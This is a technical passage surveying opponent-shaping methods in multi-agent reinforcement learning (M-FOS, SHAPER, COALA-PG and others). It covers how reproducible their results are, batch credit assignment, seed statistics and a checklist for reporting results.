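Wolfe and Plotkin found cooperation in a population where no agent shapes any other. They simulated 2,500 learners with random starting strategies, each of which played everyone and then took a plain gradient step on its average payoff. The population ended in constant defection when every learner had the same step size, but close to generous tit-for-tat when step sizes varied between 0.01 and 0.39 with the same average.

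Learners first stopped forgiving defections, whether step sizes were equal or varied. The outcome then depended on how much reciprocity remained. Most learners with equal step sizes had already stopped answering cooperation with cooperation, but when step sizes varied, enough slow learners still did so to make cooperating worthwhile for everyone else. Varied step sizes also let the population recover from disturbances to its cooperation, which Wolfe and Plotkin prove is impossible with equal step sizes.

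This matches part of the mixed-pool results. In Meulemans and colleagues' exact game, learning-aware agents trained without naive learners are plain gradient learners with equal step sizes, and they also end up defecting. This suggests that a pool may need only a source of reciprocity that persists through training, and that shaping naive learners is one way to supply it.

Weis and colleagues' fixed strategies could give agents a more direct reason to cooperate. Among strategies that respond only to the other player's last move, about one in eight drawn at random has reciprocity above one half, so cooperating with it is the better response. An agent could learn to look for such players and defect against the rest. Two agents that both did this might cooperate without either having learned to extort. Weis and colleagues' plots of partly trained agents give some support to both explanations.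 The agents open by trying to extort each other and cooperate more as the game goes on, but they defect heavily against fixed strategies that do not resemble tit-for-tat. Training with random fixed strategies that ignore the other player's moves would distinguish the two explanations, because no fixed opponent would then reward cooperation.

Shared credit can explain why DUOS cooperates with copies of itself, but it does not apply here because each agent in both sets of experiments trained on its own payoff. In the pool of recurrent agents, Meulemans and colleagues also never matched an agent with itself.

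| Set-up | What prevents mutual defection | Present until training ends | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meulemans and colleagues | Naive learners that restart in every meta-episode | Yes | Defection |
| Weis and colleagues | Random fixed strategies | Yes | Defection |
| Wolfe and Plotkin | Slow learners | Yes | Defection |
| M-FOS in meta-self-play | Naive learners | No | Not reported |

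In the last row, M-FOS pairs in the prisoner's dilemma still cooperated almost fully in Lee and colleagues' rerun, even though they trained only against each other for more than the last third of their updates. Naive learners may therefore be needed to start cooperation but not to keep it.

This could be because M-FOS agents choose a new policy after every inner episode. Even without naive learners, an M-FOS agent therefore meets an opponent that changes in response to its play, and it can learn that rewarding cooperation increases its later returns. Meulemans and colleagues' memory-one agents cannot learn this from each other, because they do not change during a meta-episode.

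The evidence is mixed on whether cooperation lasts without a pool. M-FOS pairs kept cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, but some of the A2C pairs did not, and one of three M-FOS pairs failed to cooperate in Lee and colleagues' version of the Coin Game. A direct test would be to train COALA-PG agents in the mixed pool until they cooperate, then remove the naive learners and continue training. Neither Meulemans and colleagues nor Weis and colleagues report such a run.

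## Training choices that change the result

Lee and colleagues ran M-FOS against a naive learner at matching pennies, using the learning rate of 0.0002 given in Lu and colleagues' paper. M-FOS won 0.134 per round, compared with the published 0.20. With the rate of 0.002 used in the script that Lu and colleagues released for this pairing, M-FOS won 0.194. The learning rate sets how far the outer optimiser moves the shaper's weights in each training update, and the lower rate reduced winnings by nearly a third.

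At the lower rate, the rerun came close to the published score in the prisoner's dilemma, so a check in that game alone would have missed the problem. The gap is about as large as the one between PPO (0.20) and the genetic algorithm (0.13) in the original matching pennies results, so a comparison of two outer optimisers means little unless both have had a similar search over settings. Lee and colleagues don't report a longer run at the lower rate, which would show whether that rate produces a worse shaper or only slows training.

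### Published settings and released code

M-FOS was not the only method whose paper and code disagreed.

| Method and game | Setting | In the paper | In the released code |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, matching pennies | Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| SHAPER, prisoner's dilemma | Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| SHAPER, prisoner's dilemma | Training generations | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| SHAPER, prisoner's dilemma | Memory units | 25 | 16 |

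For SHAPER, Lee and colleagues used the values in the code, because the memory size there agrees with a parameter count elsewhere in the paper. The reward formula in Reciprocator's paper passed the shaping check on none of eight seeds, while the released code passed on all eight. However, LOQA, which shapes opponents through estimates of their values, reproduced its published policy on one of three seeds with the paper's settings and on none with the code's.

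### Match format

The same SHAPER network earned 3.63 per round against naive learners in 100 episodes of 100 rounds and 2.67 in 50 matches of 20 rounds. Mutual cooperation gives 3 per round, so the second result alone would suggest that SHAPER cannot exploit a naive learner.

The shorter format has a tenth as many rounds, so the shaper has less time to profit after steering the learner. The network had also learned to time its moves for longer matches. Retraining in the short format should fix only the second problem. Retraining raised the score to 2.97, recovering 0.30 of the 0.96 that SHAPER had lost. The rest of the loss may come from the format itself or from too little retraining.

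The effect varies by method and game. In matching pennies, SHAPER retrained in the short format won 0.719 and 0.757 per round in the two seats, above the respective pass marks of 0.34 and 0.52. DUOS averaged 1.945 over the first 10 matches of the prisoner's dilemma tournament and 2.182 over all 50.

Training settings can also confound comparisons within one paper. Meulemans and colleagues report less zapping in CleanUp-lite when COALA-PG agents from the mixed pool met each other than in the experiment with only naive learners as opponents. But the meta-episodes lasted 5 episodes in the first case and 100 in the second, and the outer optimisers also differed, so the change of opponents may explain only part of the difference.

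### The opponent's speed

Lu and colleagues list the naive learner's step size in the prisoner's dilemma as 1, and Lee and colleagues list the same learner's as 25. The numbers differ because the first multiplies the gradient of the discounted total payoff and the second multiplies the gradient of the average. With a discount of 0.96, the total is 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25 times the average. The exact-gradient learners in Meulemans and colleagues have a step size of 5 on the total with a discount of 0.95, which is equivalent to 100 on the average. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling the step size.

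DUOS trained against learners with a step size of 3, then between 1 and 10, all applied to the average payoff. In the tournament it met a learner with a step size of 25. If the shaper defects for a whole match, a learner that cooperates 95% of the time regardless of past moves drops to about 88% after one update at the tournament's step size, but only to about 94% at a step size of 3. A shaper trained only against the slow learner may therefore defect for too long against the fast one.

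DUOS still earned 3.96 per round against the fast learner. Lee and colleagues report no tournament match against a slower one, so the effect of the mismatch is unknown. A mismatch may even help the shaper. At matching pennies, M-FOS won more than twice as much against the tournament's faster learner as against the one it had trained on, though the match format also differed.

### Learners that update on a batch

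When payoffs come from sampled play, a naive learner usually plays $B$ games in parallel and updates on their average. This creates a problem for a shaper that trains by policy gradient, because each of its moves has two effects. A move changes the shaper's payoff for the rest of the current episode, but only in its own game. It also slightly changes the learner's update, which affects how the learner then plays in all $B$ games.

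Take $B=4$ and suppose the shaper is deciding whether to cooperate at some point in one game.

1. Cooperating costs the shaper 1 in that game during the current episode.
2. If the shaper cooperated at the same point in all four games, the learner would become more cooperative, and the shaper would earn 3 more per game over the later episodes.
3. One game supplies a quarter of the learner's data, so cooperating in that game alone moves the learner about a quarter as far. The shaper then earns 0.75 more in each of the four games.
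4. Across the four games, the shaper loses 1 and gains 4 × 0.75 = 3. It is 2 better off in total, or 0.5 per game.

A policy gradient should therefore make this move more likely, but whether it does depends on how it credits payoffs to the move. Let $C_b$ be the shaper's payoff in the rest of the current episode in game $b$, $F_b$ its payoff in that game over later episodes, and $\bar F$ the average of $F_b$ over all games. The table gives the credit under three rules and the change in that credit when the shaper cooperates.

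| Rule | Credit for a move in game $b$ | Current episode | Later episodes | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | $C_b/B+\bar F$ | −0.25 | +0.75 | +0.50 |
| M-FOS | $C_b+\bar F$ | −1 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Batch-unaware | $C_b+F_b$ | −1 | +0.75 | −0.25 |

COALA-PG makes cooperation more likely and the other two rules make it less likely, although cooperating increases total reward. More generally, let $B$ be the batch size, $c$ the immediate loss of reward from cooperating, and $G$ the later gain per game if the shaper cooperated in every game. The true benefit is $(G-c)/B$, which is also the change in credit under COALA-PG. Under M-FOS the change is $G/B-c$, so the rule makes cooperation more likely only if $G$ is more than $B$ times $c$. Meulemans and colleagues used batches of 16 in the prisoner's dilemma and 32 or 64 in CleanUp-lite, so $G$ would have to be more than 16 times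 $c$ in the first and more than 32 or 64 times $c$ in the second.

COALA-PG also adds up the contributions of the parallel games instead of averaging them. In the example the sum is 4 × 0.5 = 2, which is what the shaper would gain per game by cooperating in all four. With an average, the learning signal would shrink toward zero as the batch grew.

Meulemans and colleagues measured the imbalance in their mixed-pool prisoner's dilemma by comparing the part of the gradient that comes from later episodes, which carries the shaping signal, with the part from the current episode. The two parts were balanced under COALA-PG, but the shaping part was small by comparison under the other two rules. They say this is why agents trained with M-FOS's rule never learned to shape naive learners.

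The correction applies only to opponents that learn from the batch. Parallel games against another learning-aware agent are independent, so the batch-unaware credit is correct for them. In a mixed pool, the training code therefore has to track which kind of opponent produced each game, though the agent does not need this information. Meulemans and colleagues also found it helpful to centre the advantage estimates separately for the two kinds.

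This argument applies to M-FOS's Coin Game rule but not to its original matrix-game results, which used exact payoffs and had no batch of sampled games. Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed the rule from the released code, because the M-FOS paper doesn't describe how it handles the batch, and tested it with a single recurrent network in place of M-FOS's original pair. The original M-FOS trained on 512 parallel Coin Games, where the shaping signal should have been very weak, and still beat the learner by a wide margin. Either the dilution does less harm in practice than the argument implies, or much of that margin came from M-FOS's head start in skill.

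### The outer optimiser and memory

Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms avoid the credit assignment problem because they score a whole network by its total payoff, not move by move. Khan and colleagues trained M-FOS against naive learners both with evolution strategies and with reinforcement learning. They used the Coin Game and two larger grid games from the Melting Pot test environments, one based on the prisoner's dilemma and the other on matching pennies. The table gives the shaper's average payoff per episode over 100 seeds. The Good Shepherd is a fixed policy with no memory of its own.

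| Shaper | Coin Game | Grid prisoner's dilemma | Grid matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 4.63 | 22.44 | 0.14 |
| M-FOS, evolution strategies | 3.13 | 15.49 | 0.11 |
| M-FOS, reinforcement learning | 0.94 | 7.42 | 0.04 |
| Good Shepherd | 5.44 | 16.16 | 0.00 |

M-FOS's payoff in every game was at least twice as high with evolution strategies as with reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning, M-FOS did only slightly better in the grid prisoner's dilemma than two naive learners who trained together (5.56 each). Khan and colleagues conclude that only evolutionary training works in games this long. The batch problem may be part of the reason. That explanation would also fit the original matrix games, where there was no batch and PPO beat the genetic algorithm against naive learners, though the genetic algorithm beat PPO against LOLA.

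Testing a shaper only in the Coin Game could lead a designer to conclude that it doesn't need memory. The Good Shepherd did better than SHAPER there but won nothing at grid matching pennies, where a learner can work out the best reply to any fixed policy. Khan and colleagues argue that simple strategies are enough to shape learners in the Coin Game.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* distinguishes memory within an episode, which a shaper needs to reward or punish recent moves, from memory across episodes, which it needs to follow how the learner is changing. The paper finds both necessary for shaping. M-FOS uses a separate network for each, while SHAPER needs only one network for both.

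SHAPER also averages its memory across the batch. At each step, it replaces its memory state $h_b$ for game $b$ with

$$w\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}h_k+(1-w)\,h_b$$

The first part pools information from all the games, and the second keeps track of the shaper's own game. This averaging improved M-FOS in some environments but was not essential for SHAPER. Averaging changes the information the shaper has when it moves, while COALA-PG's correction changes how much credit the move gets in training, so a shaper trained by policy gradient could use both.

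### How the 2026 audit worked

Lee and colleagues checked every rival method before entering it in their tournament. They wrote down each check and its pass mark before running it, except for the second attempt at COALA-PG's mixed pool. Where a paper had a comparable result, they tried to reproduce it with different seeds.

| Method | Check | Pass mark | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | Score against a naive learner | −0.51 ± 0.1 | −0.476, −0.474 | Entered |
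| Reciprocator | Seeds that show shaping | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 with released code | Entered |
| COALA-PG* | Return against naive learners | 0.40 | 1.376, 1.401 | Entered in one game |
| SHAPER | Score in the short format | 3.15 | 2.97 | Entered with a flag |
| LOQA | Seeds that match the published policy | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 at best | Excluded |
| Advantage Alignment | Seeds that match the published policy | Published cooperation rates | 0 of 6 | Excluded |

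LOLA-OM and POLA-OM* had no pass mark, but the code they build on reproduced earlier results. Exact LOLA scored −1.04, compared with a published −1.06, and the POLA update matched the released code to within a billionth. The COALA-PG mixed pool and M-FOS's self-play in the Coin Game both failed to reach their pass marks.

Some checks were easier to pass than others. In Chicken, M-FOS only had to score higher than the naive learner. SHAPER's check in Chicken and Stag Hunt tested only whether training had run properly, and M-FOS-H had no published result to match. In the prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER's pass mark was the midpoint between 3.63 and 2.67, so it could pass by recovering half of the loss without matching its paper's result.

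Most of the pass marks set only a minimum. The rebuilt COALA-PG scored more than three times its mark, and M-FOS scored 70.89 in the Coin Game, where 33.2 was enough to pass. But a result far above the published one can also mean that the rerun differs from the original, and Lee and colleagues flagged M-FOS in that game for this reason. The range set around M-FOS's prisoner's dilemma score is a better check because it would catch an error in either direction.

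Reciprocator passed its part of the Coin Game check, leading naive learners to pick up their own coins 61.7% of the time. But in one of two control runs, a pair of naive learners without Reciprocator reached 53.1%, above the 52% limit for controls, so Lee and colleagues called the check uninformative. They also scored the tournament without Reciprocator. The other four entrants kept their order, but DUOS's average fell from 0.048 to −0.087 per step, so its positive score had depended on having a weak opponent in the tournament.

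### What three to five seeds can support

Each entrant that needed training had three or five seeds. Playing 128 meta-episodes for every pair of seeds measures the score of those two networks precisely, but only training more seeds can give a better estimate of what another training run would produce.

If each training run fails independently with probability $f$, the chance that all $n$ runs succeed is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $f$ gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible when every run succeeds.

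| Seeds, all successful | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |

A method that fails almost half the time could still succeed in five runs out of five. In one version of the Coin Game, two of three M-FOS pairs learned to cooperate, and an experiment with three seeds might easily have missed the third pair's failure.

Intervals based on so few runs are also less reliable than their stated confidence levels imply. Lee and colleagues calculate 95% intervals for rescaled scores by resampling training seeds with replacement. With three seeds, one resample in 27 contains only the worst seed, and one in 27 contains only the best. Each share is more than 2.5%, so for one method's raw score in a single game, the interval runs from the worst seed to the best. That range contains the true median only 75% of the time.

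Five seeds are enough to detect large effects. When Lee and colleagues froze DUOS's final policy, the naive learner's cooperation in the last match fell by 79 percentage points (interval 75 to 82). But small differences are hard to measure with so few seeds. Training against exploiters changed DUOS's average in the prisoner's dilemma tournament by 0.020 (interval −0.151 to 0.191), so an improvement of 0.1 could have gone unnoticed. LOLA-OM came second in that tournament with 1.96 and SHAPER third with 1.94, but three SHAPER seeds are too few to establish that order.

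A method's final results should come from seeds that were not used for tuning. Meulemans and colleagues compared 24 combinations of settings for each method in the prisoner's dilemma, then ran new seeds with the best one. Reporting the tuning runs would have overstated the result, because the best of 24 averages is partly due to luck. The main tables in Lu and colleagues' paper favour M-FOS in a similar way, because they show the better of two optimisers for each pairing.

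### Checklist for reporting a pairing

1. **Define the game and the learner.** Give all four payoffs, the discount and the learner's step size, and say whether that step applies to the total or the average payoff.
2. **Say who trained against whom.** Name every opponent in training, and say whether the two players trained together, share weights or come from separate runs.
3. **Reproduce one published pairing first.** Set a range around the published score before running it, and list every setting on which the paper and the code disagree.
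4. **Train in the format you test.** If that isn't possible, report scores in both formats.
5. **Vary the learner's speed.** Test the shaper at the training speed and at speeds several times slower and faster.
6. **Describe the batch.** For sampled play, give the number of parallel games behind each update and the weight that training puts on current and later payoffs.
7. **Treat opening policies equally.** Let both players choose their first policy or neither, since in Chicken the first move can decide the match.
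8. **Run the controls.** Replace the shaper with a second naive learner, then with its own final policy, frozen.
9. **Keep tuning seeds separate.** Choose settings on one set of seeds and report results from another.
10. **Report every seed.** Give both players' payoffs for each one, over the whole meta-episode and in the last episode, and count the runs that failed.
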